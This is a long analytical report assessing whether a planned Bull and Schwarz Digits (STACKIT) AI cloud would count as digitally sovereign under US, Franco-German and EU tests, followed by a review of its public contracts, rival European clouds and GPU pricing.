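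Schwarz Digits has a conflict of interest because it grades products that it also sells. It uses the grading system in its sales process, and partners receive badges to show customers. The accounting firm BDO has audited the grading model, which gives some reassurance about the method, but customers should still ask who checked each product's grade. A single grade can also hide an important weakness. A service could score well for its German operator, German data centre and open-source software while running entirely on accelerators that only one American company can supply.

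The defenders are right that control comes in degrees, but that is also a reason not to use "sovereign" without qualification. The label is fair for how the planned system would be operated, since a German company would run it in its own buildings and could keep it running for years without American help. It is misleading for the hardware, which Lucas's phrase "more European" describes better. Bull and Schwarz Digits could avoid most of the criticism by naming the foreign parts in their contracts and stating how many months of spares they hold for each.

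## Would the plan meet official tests of digital sovereignty?

A joint AI system on STACKIT would probably pass most official tests of digital sovereignty, but with American accelerators it could not reach the highest level in the European Commission's scheme. Its legal position is good because the cloud operator and the server maker both have European owners. Its dependence on foreign chips would count heavily under the Commission's scheme, less under a Franco-German definition that lets strengths offset weaknesses, and hardly at all under a proposed EU law on public procurement.

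### How an American order reaches data in Europe

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the extraterritorial law that European cloud customers worry about most. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to give prosecutors a customer's emails stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there. Under the act, such warrants apply wherever the data is stored.

Suppose American prosecutors are investigating a company that borrows from the German bank in the earlier example, and they want its loan file. They would go through four steps:

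1. They ask an American judge for a warrant and show probable cause to believe that the file contains evidence of a crime.
2. The judge must have jurisdiction over the cloud provider. An American company always meets this condition, and a foreign company may meet it if it does enough business in the United States.
3. The provider must have the file in its "possession, custody, or control". A parent company can normally give its subsidiary instructions, so an American cloud company cannot avoid the order by having a German subsidiary run its data centre in Frankfurt.
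4. The provider hands over the file or goes to court to object.

A provider has only narrow grounds for objecting to an order. The act includes a procedure for orders that conflict with foreign law, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the act, as Britain and Australia have. The EU opened talks on such an agreement in 2019. Where no agreement applies, a provider can ask the judge to weigh the foreign country's interests, but the judge may still enforce the order. Obeying it might then break EU law, because under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign order to hand over personal data generally has force only if it is based on an international agreement.

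Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said this had not happened so far. American intelligence agencies have also had the power, under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to make communications companies help them monitor foreigners abroad without an individual warrant.

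European ownership helps because it usually stops the process at the second step. The prosecutors could still ask Germany for the loan file under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and Germany might well agree. But German authorities would decide under German law, and the bank or its customer could challenge the decision in a German court.

### Is STACKIT beyond the act's reach?

In *Der Sovereign Stack im Public Sector*, a June 2026 announcement with the software company Codesphere, Schwarz Digits says STACKIT's infrastructure has no dependencies under the US CLOUD Act. But STACKIT's parent does business in the United States, and some products on STACKIT come from American companies, which complicates the claim.

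Schwarz Group runs close to 200 Lidl stores on the American East Coast. In an opinion for the German interior ministry that became public in December 2025, legal scholars at the University of Cologne found that control over data matters more than its location. They also warned that American orders can reach a purely European company if it has relevant business in the United States.

Schwarz's American grocery stores probably do not give US courts access to the data of STACKIT's customers. The courts have jurisdiction over the company that runs the stores, but that company has no evident right to open a German bank's files on a sister company's servers. Prosecutors would need to show that the court also has jurisdiction over the German cloud company. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to let plaintiffs sue the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina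 merely because an American subsidiary sold cars in California. That precedent favours STACKIT, though in 2025 the same court gave Congress more room to extend federal courts' power over foreign organisations.

STACKIT would be more exposed to American demands for data if it sold cloud services in the United States or employed administrators there. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for the French cloud company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police customer data from servers outside Canada. OVHcloud contested the order. It rested on Canadian law, but American prosecutors could make much the same argument against a European provider with American customers. Schwarz Digits could reduce the doubt by stating that nobody in the United States can access STACKIT's systems.

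The American partners present a more direct risk, because their home courts clearly have jurisdiction over them. What matters is how much data each partner can reach:

- **Google Workspace:** Google has to answer an order for the documents it stores, but it can hand over only unreadable text where STACKIT holds the keys. It can still see some surrounding information, such as who sent an email to whom and when.
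- **Zscaler:** An order would yield little, because STACKIT runs the platform, unless Zscaler has remote access or receives logs.
- **Snowflake:** An order could yield customers' files if the software processes them in an American cloud.

The claim is therefore fair for STACKIT's own virtual machines, storage and AI models, where the remaining risk is small, but too broad for the marketplace as a whole. Bull adds little risk if it only delivers servers. If Bull still owned the servers and supplied computing as a service, or maintained them remotely, the bank would also need to ask which Bull employees could see its data and where they worked.

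### The Franco-German definition

The CLOUD Act concerns only access to data. France and Germany have agreed on a much wider test, which also covers chips, skills and the ability to change supplier. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, the two governments set up a task force to define a European digital service and develop indicators of sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*. They published the result on 17 June 2026.

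The joint Franco-German paper that the German digital ministry (BMDS) released with *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies including hardware". A state, public body or company must be able to do this independently and securely, and keep the final decision over its own activities. Because the definition includes hardware, Bull and Schwarz Digits could not meet it through European ownership and data storage alone.

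The paper breaks the definition into six dimensions:

- **Enforcement** is the ability to impose one's own conditions by legal, economic and political means. The criteria include a top holding company with headquarters in the EU, disclosure of dependencies on other countries, and limits on foreign access to data.
- **Technological capability** covers the research, skills and industry needed to design and use important technologies.
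- **Economic value** concerns how much of a product's value, research and skilled employment is in the EU.
- **Data protection** includes safeguards against foreign laws and the use of technologies that protect privacy.
- **Substitutability** is the ability to change provider or technology within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.
- **Infrastructure resilience** requires data centres under domestic control, reliable supplies of components and, in future, mainly European solutions.

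The two governments say that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. They want stricter requirements where the risks are greater. A cloud for a town's library catalogue could therefore have weaknesses that would be unacceptable in a hospital. This is practical, since no European provider would do well in every dimension. But the paper gives no weights or minimum levels, so two assessors could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

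The paper is also not legally binding, and its main purpose is to influence EU legislation. It sets no conditions on what private companies buy and does not require any government to spend money. It leaves out defence and national security, although Bull's most sensitive work is in those areas and the partners hope to attract customers in "strategic" industries.

The paper could still affect sales. BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026) describes a new platform for companies, researchers and officials. One of the platform's first tasks is to compile a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for buyers. A listing would help STACKIT win customers, especially small public bodies that cannot assess a cloud themselves. The compilers will have to decide how far a good legal position can make up for the use of foreign chips.

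### The Commission's levels and score

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is a more exact test, and STACKIT has already taken it. The framework sets eight objectives for companies that want to sell cloud services to EU institutions. The table shows the weight of each objective and how Bull servers with American accelerators would probably affect STACKIT's result.

| Objective | Weight | What the assessors examine | Probable effect of Bull's servers |
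|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Owners, financing and jobs in the EU | Slightly positive |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign law | Little change |
| Data and AI | 10% | Control of encryption keys, origin of AI models | Little change |
| Operational | 15% | Ability to run the service without foreign suppliers | Positive, through Bull's engineers |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of parts, firmware and software | Mixed |
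| Technology | 15% | Open standards, independence in processors and accelerators | Mixed |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, independent security updates | Little change |
| Environmental | 5% | Energy use, recycling, emissions | Positive, through liquid cooling |

The Commission uses these objectives in two ways. It first gives the service a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL, for each objective:

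- **SEAL-0:** Foreign companies have exclusive control under foreign law.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law applies formally but is hard to enforce.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain.
- **SEAL-3:** Foreign companies have only marginal control.
- **SEAL-4:** The EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that falls below one of them. An excellent legal position therefore cannot make up for an unacceptable supply chain.

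The Commission then calculates a score, which helps to rank the bids that remain:

sovereignty score = sum of (points received ÷ maximum points) × weight, over all eight objectives

The formula lets high scores on some objectives offset low scores on others, so a service with full marks for seven objectives and none for its supply chain would still score 80%. European assembly might add little to the total. The supply chain has a weight of 20%, so if buying servers from Angers instead of Asia raised STACKIT's supply-chain result from 30% to 50% of the available points, its total score would rise by four percentage points.

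STACKIT reached SEAL-3 in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). It was one of four winners of a €180 million tender that required at least SEAL-2. Scaleway and a group led by Post Telecom, which includes OVHcloud, also reached SEAL-3. A group led by the Belgian company Proximus reached SEAL-2 with a service partly based on Google technology. The Commission calculated the bidders' scores from 48 criteria, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

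The Commission's assessment is the best official evidence for STACKIT's claim to be sovereign, but it does not cover the plan with Bull. The Commission assessed the services in STACKIT's bid seven months before the memorandum. It mainly wanted managed platforms on which developers can build and run software, so the result is of little use in judging a new system with dense AI racks.

The Commission's April announcement also overstates what SEAL-3 means by saying that services at this level are immune from supply-chain disruption by companies outside the EU. But a halt in deliveries of American chips would prevent STACKIT from expanding. The framework's own term for foreign influence at this level, "marginal control", is more accurate for a service that nobody abroad can easily switch off.

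The plan cannot currently meet SEAL-4, which the Commission says requires a full EU supply chain from chips to software. None of the four winners achieved it. Bull could bring STACKIT closer to SEAL-4 by supplying European assembly and its own network, but it could not supply European accelerators.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission's framework applies to its own purchases, and other buyers can choose to adopt it. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would create compulsory rules for public bodies throughout the EU. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree on the text, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

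The European Parliament presented a report on 11 November that aims to reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI services, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Members want the Cloud and AI Development Act to give Europe more control over essential technology and help its companies compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the act as legislation in progress. It notes that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

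The proposal has four "Union assurance levels", which are separate from the similarly named SEAL levels. The table summarises the main requirements described in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, and adds the likely obstacles for the joint system.

| Level | Main requirements | Likely obstacle for the joint system |
|---|---|---|
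| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | None apparent |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU, a European security certificate, source-code audits of foreign software | NVIDIA's closed software |
| 3 | European ownership and control, or an owner from an approved country | None beyond level 2 |
| 4 | Provider controls all software, with no foreign control over its development | NVIDIA's drivers and programming tools |

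STACKIT's ownership should satisfy level 3, but a provider must also meet every requirement of the levels below. Level 2 requires source-code audits, so STACKIT might need NVIDIA to show auditors the unpublished part of its driver code. If NVIDIA refused, STACKIT could fail both levels despite its European ownership. This would not be a problem if the final rules did not count drivers and programming tools as part of the cloud service.

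Level 2 also requires a provider to separate itself legally, technically and organisationally from any subsidiaries outside the EU. Lidl's American stores belong to a sister company of STACKIT, so the rule may not apply to them. Schwarz Digits would still be wise to document the separation, since the same evidence would help it resist a CLOUD Act order.

#### What public buyers would have to do

Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), governments would have one year after the act enters into force to identify public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, which could include activities in healthcare, energy, policing or defence. Governments would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity and repeat the assessment at least every two years. Other public bodies would have to use services at level 1.

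A public body would have up to 12 months to change provider if it needed to. It could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, such as when no suitable service existed or the cost would be disproportionate. If the act entered into force at the end of 2027, the first assessments would be due by the end of 2028, and some public bodies could take until the end of 2029 to change provider. STACKIT should therefore not count on the act to bring it many customers before then.

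The German bank would not have to follow the buying rules, because it is a private company. Banks and other companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory.

Bull would benefit from a separate rule that would require public bodies to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European technology industry when they buy innovative cloud services or AI systems. One criterion is the use of computing hardware designed or manufactured in the EU. Covington notes that the explanatory text suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for all such criteria together. Using Bull's servers from Angers might earn STACKIT some of those points, which could decide a close competition but would not make up for a high price.

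#### Does the proposal ask enough?

In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), published on the day of the memorandum, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. They estimate that about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1. They say that American cloud companies could still take part in level 2 services, and that the Commission could later approve a non-EU country for level 3.

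Their most relevant criticism for Bull is that the sovereignty assessment expressly excludes hardware. They want the EU to add critical components and supply chains, because software and hardware depend on each other. The possible difficulty with NVIDIA's drivers supports their point, because the proposal could treat the driver as a serious dependency while ignoring the chip that needs it.

The exclusion has a practical justification. If the act required European accelerators at level 3 or 4, public bodies would have no large AI service to buy at those levels. They would all have to use the exceptions, which would weaken the whole system. Requiring providers to disclose their chip suppliers and stocks of spare parts would be a more workable first step.

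The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models has strengthened the political case for the act. The withdrawal came nine days after the Commission presented its proposals, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. A test limited to data access would be too narrow, because customers lost a service even though nobody had taken their data.

### Grading the plan

The six Franco-German dimensions suit the memorandum best because they cover both the cloud and the hardware. The official paper contains no grades, so those in the next table are a judgement based on the public evidence. "Strong" means the system would meet most of the criteria, "moderate" means it would have a substantial gap, and "weak" means it would depend on foreign suppliers for something essential. The table assumes the joint system would use NVIDIA or AMD accelerators.

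| Dimension | Grade | Evidence | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Strong | German and French owners, German cloud operator, low exposure to the CLOUD Act | Foreign suppliers of the joint system |
| Technological capability | Moderate | Bull's supercomputers, network and AI platform, but no accelerator of its own | Who would design which parts |
| Economic value | Not disclosed | Assembly in Angers and cloud jobs in Germany, but chips from abroad | Investment, prices and European share of value |
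| Data protection | Moderate | Data under German control, but no listed memory encryption for GPU machines | Site, access rights and Bull's role in maintenance |
| Substitutability | Moderate | OpenStack and plans for open server designs, but software tied to NVIDIA | Exact OCP specifications and exit terms |
| Infrastructure resilience | Weak | European data centres and assembly, but no European source of accelerators | Chip supplier, delivery guarantees and spare parts |

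The grade for enforcement is the most secure, because it depends mainly on ownership that already exists. It is still not perfect, because the joint paper calls for companies to disclose their dependencies on other countries, but the announcement published by APA-OTS names no foreign suppliers.

The plan could deserve a higher grade for technological capability if only complete systems counted. Erik Lindahl, director of NAISS, expects Bull's machine for Sweden to help develop sovereign language models and praised the company's commitment to open source. But the paper also lists microelectronics among the technologies Europe should be able to lead in, and neither partner designs AI accelerators.

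The grade for economic value depends on whether the assessors measure the AI server alone or the whole service a customer rents. Foreign chip companies receive most of the price of a server, but a customer who rents one also pays for German buildings, electricity and staff. If, for example, the server accounts for half the rental price and 80% of its cost goes abroad, 40% of the customer's payment leaves Europe. Bull and Schwarz Digits would need to publish real figures before anyone could grade them.

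The data protection grade is the easiest to improve. Schwarz Digits is working with the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, on cloud services for public administration, and planned to meet the requirements for a "confidential" public cloud in 2026 with STACKIT Public Cloud Restricted. If the partners extended such protection to the joint AI servers and encrypted the memory of GPU machines, the grade could rise to "strong" without any change in the supply of chips.

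### If nothing can offset the chips

If strengths in some areas can offset weaknesses in others, the plan passes for many ordinary uses. The bank mainly needs to keep its loan files confidential and its assistant running. STACKIT's ownership and downloaded models help with both, and a halt in chip deliveries would do little immediate harm. The bank could reasonably accept weak infrastructure resilience in exchange for strong legal control.

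The same reasoning would be less convincing for a public body that needed to double its computing capacity every year. A shortage of accelerators would defeat its main purpose, and legal protection could not make up for that. The joint paper allows for this difference by making offsetting depend on the context.

If strengths in other areas cannot offset a weak supply chain, the plan's overall grade falls to weak, its lowest individual grade. The argument for this stricter rule is that one missing component can stop a whole project. But every large AI cloud that uses American accelerators would get the same grade, so a buyer could not use the rule to choose between them.

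The Commission's framework offers a better compromise, because a buyer can set a different minimum for each objective. A ministry could require SEAL-3 for legal control, data and operations, but for the supply chain accept SEAL-2, under which important foreign dependencies may remain. It could then ask for a stock of spare parts in the contract. The joint system would have a good chance of meeting those minimums. If the ministry required SEAL-3 for every objective, the outcome would depend on whether assessors treated NVIDIA's control over the accelerators as marginal. They could not decide that until the partners named the chips.

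## Who would buy it, and what else could they choose?

STACKIT won or joined several public contracts in 2026, but their published terms don't guarantee it any revenue. The two largest have ceilings of about €250 million each, and STACKIT shares both with competitors. Customers who want AI computing from a European company can already rent NVIDIA accelerators from Deutsche Telekom, OVHcloud or Scaleway. Bull hopes to sell its servers to some of these rivals too.

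### Two contracts for €250 million

Two German contracts from spring 2026 are easy to confuse because their ceilings are almost identical. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*, compared the official award notices and found that the contracts had different buyers and winners.

The first buyer was GovTech Deutschland, an association that brings public bodies together with technology companies. Its subsidiary received three bids and signed a contract on 29 April with Bechtle, a German IT services company. Bechtle runs a portal where federal, state and local bodies can order cloud services from several providers. The contract lasts two years and can be extended twice, by a year each time.

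Bechtle lists seven clouds in the initial portfolio of GovTech Deutschland's €250 million framework: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Exoscale, Telekom's T Cloud Public, STACKIT and Bechtle's own. Public bodies could spend the full amount without buying anything from STACKIT. Schwarz Digits' *STACKIT included in the cloud portfolio of GovTech Deutschland’s €250 million framework* (2026) makes STACKIT's position sound stronger, quoting Bernie Wagner as saying that "winning this contract" proves European infrastructure can meet the rules for government and healthcare. However, Bechtle won the contract, and the three American clouds qualified for the same portfolio.

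A political dispute could also hold back orders. Municipal IT providers and a working group of Germany's computer science association accuse GovTech Deutschland of building its own platforms alongside the official ones, and question whether ministries may give it work without a tender. Bechtle won its contract in open competition, so the dispute does not threaten the award, but it could reduce the number of projects that need Bechtle's portal.

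The second contract is closer to Bull's business because it requires accelerators. The German digital ministry wanted a shared platform on which public bodies can run AI applications. It received six bids and signed contracts on 19 May with two winners, Telekom's IT services company T-Systems and the German IT firm SVA. Telekom bid with SAP and came first, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to build sovereign AI platform for the German federal government*. Google and the German IT company adesso had challenged the procedure but withdrew their complaints.

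STACKIT belongs to SVA's group. According to STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty* (2026), SVA designs and integrates the system, Codesphere supplies the platform software and STACKIT provides the cloud underneath. The award notice names only T-Systems and SVA and lists the subcontractors as not yet known, so the evidence for STACKIT's role comes from the companies. The first applications will be KIPITZ, which processes documents, and a tool to speed up planning and building permits.

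### How much of the money is certain?

STACKIT values the ministry's project at about €250 million, but that is the most the ministry may spend. In the tender notice, BMDS (2025) estimated the volume at €208 million over four years and set the ceiling at €249.6 million, both before tax. It did not guarantee bidders any particular amount of work. The first one-year term ends in May 2027, before Bull is likely to have many spare racks, but the ministry can extend the contract three times.

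The funding was also not fully certain. The October 2025 notice lists €200 million as secured, but for €195 million of this there was only a "reasonable expectation" of funding. The ministry called a further €49.5 million uncertain. Later budgets may have settled more of the money.

Chizhik (2026), in *Germany Stack*, reports that the ministry split the contract between T-Systems and SAP on one side and SVA, Schwarz Digits and Codesphere on the other. An equal split of the contract's ceiling would give each side about €125 million, or €31 million a year, which SVA's group would have to divide among three companies.

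The Dutch government has not promised STACKIT any particular amount either. In April it signed a framework agreement with the company that is open to any government organisation. Digital Government's *Government secures deal with cloud platform STACKIT* (2026) states that participation is optional and that there is no minimum spending. The agreement saves each ministry from negotiating separately, gives the government audit rights and covers termination if a company from outside the European Economic Area takes control of STACKIT.

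In May the Dutch telecoms company KPN agreed to sell STACKIT's cloud under its own name. KPN will house the equipment in its data centres, and they expect to open the Dutch region in mid-2027, according to STACKIT's *KPN and Schwarz Digits launch European sovereign cloud for the Netherlands* (2026). Until then, KPN's customers can use the German and Austrian sites. Only KPN and its partners may sell the joint service, so KPN will presumably keep part of the revenue. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, had already signed a major deal with Schwarz Group, according to Techzine's *KPN launches sovereign cloud with STACKIT in the Netherlands*.

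STACKIT also hosts openDesk, the open-source office package. The German centre for digital sovereignty gave the main contract to the IT company B1 Systems for an initial two years, and B1 uses STACKIT's data centres, according to Kommune21's *SaaS-Angebot für openDesk*. Email, chat and shared files run on ordinary servers, so this work gives STACKIT little reason to buy AI racks from Bull. Hosting openDesk also does little to tie customers to STACKIT. A government-funded project with IONOS, STACKIT and T-Systems moved running installations from one cloud to another, openDesk reports.

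| Contract | Main contractor | Ceiling | STACKIT's part | Guaranteed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech Deutschland | Bechtle | €250 million | One of seven clouds | None published |
| Digital ministry's AI platform | T-Systems and SVA | €249.6 million | Infrastructure for SVA | None |
| Dutch government | STACKIT | None published | Sole provider under this agreement | None |
| KPN | KPN sells to customers | Not disclosed | Cloud in KPN's data centres | Not disclosed |
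| openDesk hosting | B1 Systems | Not disclosed | Hosting | Not disclosed |

STACKIT's possible revenue from the contracts gives a rough idea of what they could mean for Bull. If public bodies spent both German ceilings in full over four years, an equal seventh of the GovTech money would bring STACKIT about €9 million a year, before deducting Bechtle's share. If SVA's group received half of the ministry's money and STACKIT received half of that, STACKIT would earn about €16 million more a year. STACKIT also shares the European Commission's €180 million cloud contract with three other winners, and an equal quarter over six years would add €7.5 million a year.

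The total is about €32 million a year, or roughly 1.5% of Schwarz Digits' revenue. Judging by the contract prices of Bull's supercomputers, a Bull rack costs up to about €4.1 million. STACKIT could therefore buy about eight racks a year if it spent all this income on them, leaving nothing for electricity, buildings or staff. The Angers factory might be able to offer it 29 to 72 a year from 2028.

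The public contracts of 2026 cannot justify a large order from Bull, although public bodies may choose STACKIT more often than an equal division would imply, and new contracts will follow. To justify such an order, STACKIT would need private customers such as banks, much more demand for computing from Schwarz Group's own companies, or a developer that trains large models.

### What Chancellor Merz promised

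German policy suggests that demand will be much higher. On 2 November, the day before the memorandum, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told the Berlin conference that digital sovereignty in AI was "a truly existential question". Stanciuc (2026), in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, reports that Merz wants Germany to develop and operate its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software. Merz conceded that this would take enormous effort and named France and Canada as countries to work with.

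A Franco-German plan for servers and cloud software fits that speech well, although the plan leaves out the chips. Stanciuc's account of the speech mentions no purchase, budget or supplier, but it does mention that companies pledged to invest more than €225 billion at a summit in October. The companies include Amazon and NVIDIA, so some of the money may build capacity that competes with STACKIT.

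Germany also aims to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030. If 2026 is the starting point, capacity would have to grow by about 41% a year. Telekom said that the roughly 10,000 NVIDIA accelerators in its new Munich data centre would increase Germany's AI computing power by about half. If so, quadrupling the total would mean adding the equivalent of about 60,000 such chips, or about 90,000 if the starting figure already includes Munich.

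Schwarz Digits' site in Lübbenau could power about 46,000 newer and faster accelerators, so one private project could meet a large part of the national target without any federal orders. The target may help Schwarz Digits get permits and grid connections, but the company must still find customers for the computing. The ministry's AI platform is a better guide than the target to what the government will buy, and the platform's budget is tiny by comparison.

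### The EU's call for gigafactories

The EU is offering money for the data centres themselves. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories, its name for very large AI data centres built with private money and public support. The whole programme should cost about €30 billion. Stan reports that the EU and its member states would pay about €10 billion and private investors the rest, but that only about €1 billion is firmly committed.

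An equal split of €30 billion among seven sites would give each €4.3 billion, of which €1.4 billion would be public money. The money committed so far would not cover the public share of even one average site, so a winning consortium would depend on national budgets and future EU budgets as well as its own investors.

Stan describes each site as holding at least 100,000 advanced chips and being about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. These figures apply to a large site at its final size, and the tender also allows medium-sized sites.

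The timetable looks tight. The Commission wants the sites ready by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *Für neue KI-Generation* (2026). The deadline for large sites was 3 December, and a winner that used the full 18 months allowed would have to sign by the end of December to finish on time. The deadline for medium-sized sites is in February, so their winners would have to build in less than 18 months or open late.

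Several groups want to take part:

- **AION** is the French consortium to which Bull belongs.
- **A Nordic-Baltic group** brings together Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
- **Polarise**, a German AI cloud company that worked with Telekom on the Munich data centre, said in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium, according to APA-OTS's *Polarise plant Teilnahme an EU-Ausschreibung für die Errichtung europäischer KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).
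- **Hochtief**, the German construction company, has lost two partners. Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, cites a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and Ionos have left its group. The article appeared the day after the deadline for large sites.

The German government is pressing for a site in Germany, according to *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026).

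#### Has Schwarz Digits bid?

When the call opened, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Telekom and Schwarz Digits among the companies competing for an award. Handelsblatt had reported in December 2025 that the two were discussing a joint data centre for the programme. No confirmation of a Schwarz bid, alone or with Telekom, had been found by 5 December 2026. Schwarz Digits may have bid for a large site without announcing it, or could still apply for a medium-sized one.

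There is also no public sign that Bull would supply a Schwarz bid. Bull's only known role in the tender is in AION, which would make it a competitor of Schwarz Digits. This conflict may not be serious, because up to seven awards are available. A French and a German group could both win, and Bull could sell racks to both. The conflict would matter more if only a few projects received funding or if the factory in Angers could not supply both groups on time.

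Schwarz Digits can also manage without an award, though public money would reduce its risk. It started building in Lübbenau eight months before the call opened, and that site's €11 billion budget is more than twice the average for a gigafactory.

### What a customer could rent instead

A bank or ministry that wants AI computing under European control already has several choices. The table compares the main ones with STACKIT. "American designs" means chips from NVIDIA or the American cloud companies.

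| Cloud | Owner | Accelerators | Known scale | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STACKIT | Schwarz Group, Germany | NVIDIA H100 in its public list | Number of accelerators not published | Now, but no date for Bull's servers |
| Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud | Listed German company, more than a quarter state-owned | NVIDIA Blackwell | About 10,000 accelerators in Munich | Since early 2026 |
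| OVHcloud | Listed French company under its founding family's control | NVIDIA | Hundreds of thousands of servers, mostly without accelerators | Now |
| Scaleway | Iliad, France | NVIDIA | 1,016 H100s in one cluster in 2023, more since | Now |
| Outscale | Dassault Systèmes, France | NVIDIA | Number of accelerators not published | Now |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, United States | American designs | €7.8 billion of planned investment in Germany by 2040 | Since January 2026 |
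| Delos, Bleu and S3NS | SAP; Orange and Capgemini; Thales | American designs | Varies by operator | Varies by service |

Telekom is STACKIT's most dangerous competitor in Germany. Telekom and SAP came first in the tender for the ministry's AI platform, and Bechtle's portfolio also includes Telekom's T Cloud Public. Deutsche Telekom's *T Cloud Public for German public administration* (2026) advertises that public bodies can buy the service through Bechtle without running a lengthy tender. Telekom's Munich site already has as many accelerators as the Angers factory might supply to STACKIT in two to five years, although Bull's would be newer.

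The French companies compete on similar terms. OVHcloud and Scaleway publish prices and let a customer start with a single accelerator. Outscale specialises in sensitive work and holds SecNumCloud, a French security qualification that also requires protection from non-European law. A German ministry may still prefer a German provider that works in German and has sites nearby, and a French ministry is likely to prefer Outscale for the same reasons. The joint plan with Bull might help STACKIT overcome that preference in France, since STACKIT could tell buyers that its servers come from Angers.

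The Amazon service lets customers who already use Amazon's software keep much of what they have built. Amazon set up separate German companies with European staff to run the service, but the parent is still American, so the legal risk under the CLOUD Act is higher than with STACKIT.

Delos, Bleu and S3NS are a compromise, because European companies operate them but Delos and Bleu use Microsoft's cloud software and S3NS uses Google's. A ministry whose staff depend on Microsoft's office programs may find Delos easier to adopt than a new system. European ownership makes it harder for an American court to demand data, but the operator still needs software updates from Microsoft or Google.

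All these clouds rely on American accelerators, and the joint plan probably would too, so STACKIT would gain no advantage on chips. A customer who only wants a model to answer questions next month would hardly notice that Bull assembles and repairs its hardware in Europe.

### What an hour of computing costs

Bull and Schwarz Digits have not published a price for the joint system, but the French clouds' list prices show what it would have to compete with. In 2025 Scaleway charged €2.73 an hour before tax for a machine with one H100, and OVHcloud charged €2.80, so running one for a full month cost about €2,000 at either. Amazon charged roughly twice as much in its American data centres, about $6.88 an hour per H100 after a price cut in June 2025, although its machines connected the chips faster.

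With prices this close, even a small extra cost for European assembly would matter. A server with eight H100s cost about $269,000 in 2023. If Bull charged 5% more than an Asian manufacturer, the server would cost $13,450 more. If STACKIT used it for four years and rented out its chips 60% of the time, it would sell about 168,000 accelerator-hours. The extra cost would be 8 US cents per accelerator-hour, or about 7 euro cents, which is the same as the price gap between Scaleway and OVHcloud.

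Some customers would pay that premium. In the German ministry's tender, price counted for 30% of the score and sovereignty for 20%, so a bidder that scored clearly better on sovereignty could charge a little more and still win. But STACKIT's competitors in such tenders would often be European too, and European assembly would then be one of the few differences between them.

Utilisation matters more than the price of the server. If STACKIT rented out its chips 30% of the time instead of 60%, each rented hour would have to cover twice as much of the machine's cost. Schwarz Group could raise utilisation by having Lidl and Kaufland use accelerators that outside customers do not need. The H100 is now an old chip. The newest racks cost far more per accelerator but produce many more answers an hour, so the cost of a thousand answers is a better comparison for a bank than the hourly rate.

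### Bull also courts STACKIT's rivals

STACKIT may not be the only cloud to offer Bull's machines. When Bull announced in June that it would sell NVIDIA's NVL72, Scaleway's chief executive and Outscale's chief technology officer both publicly praised the plan. Neither company announced an order, but Bull presented both as the kind of customer it wants. Scaleway competes directly with STACKIT, and both won places in the same Commission contract.

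This makes sense for Bull, which needs more buyers than one German cloud company, especially since that company has not ordered anything. Scaleway and Outscale are French, know Bull well and could sign first. The racks would then go to whoever had a contract, and STACKIT might have to wait behind a competitor.

STACKIT would also benefit somewhat from these sales. If three or four European clouds used the same racks, Bull could spread its engineering costs over more machines and afford a larger stock of spare parts. Customers could also move demanding AI applications between clouds with fewer unexpected problems, which public buyers increasingly want. Schwarz Digits has likewise kept its options open by signing a partnership with Fujitsu.

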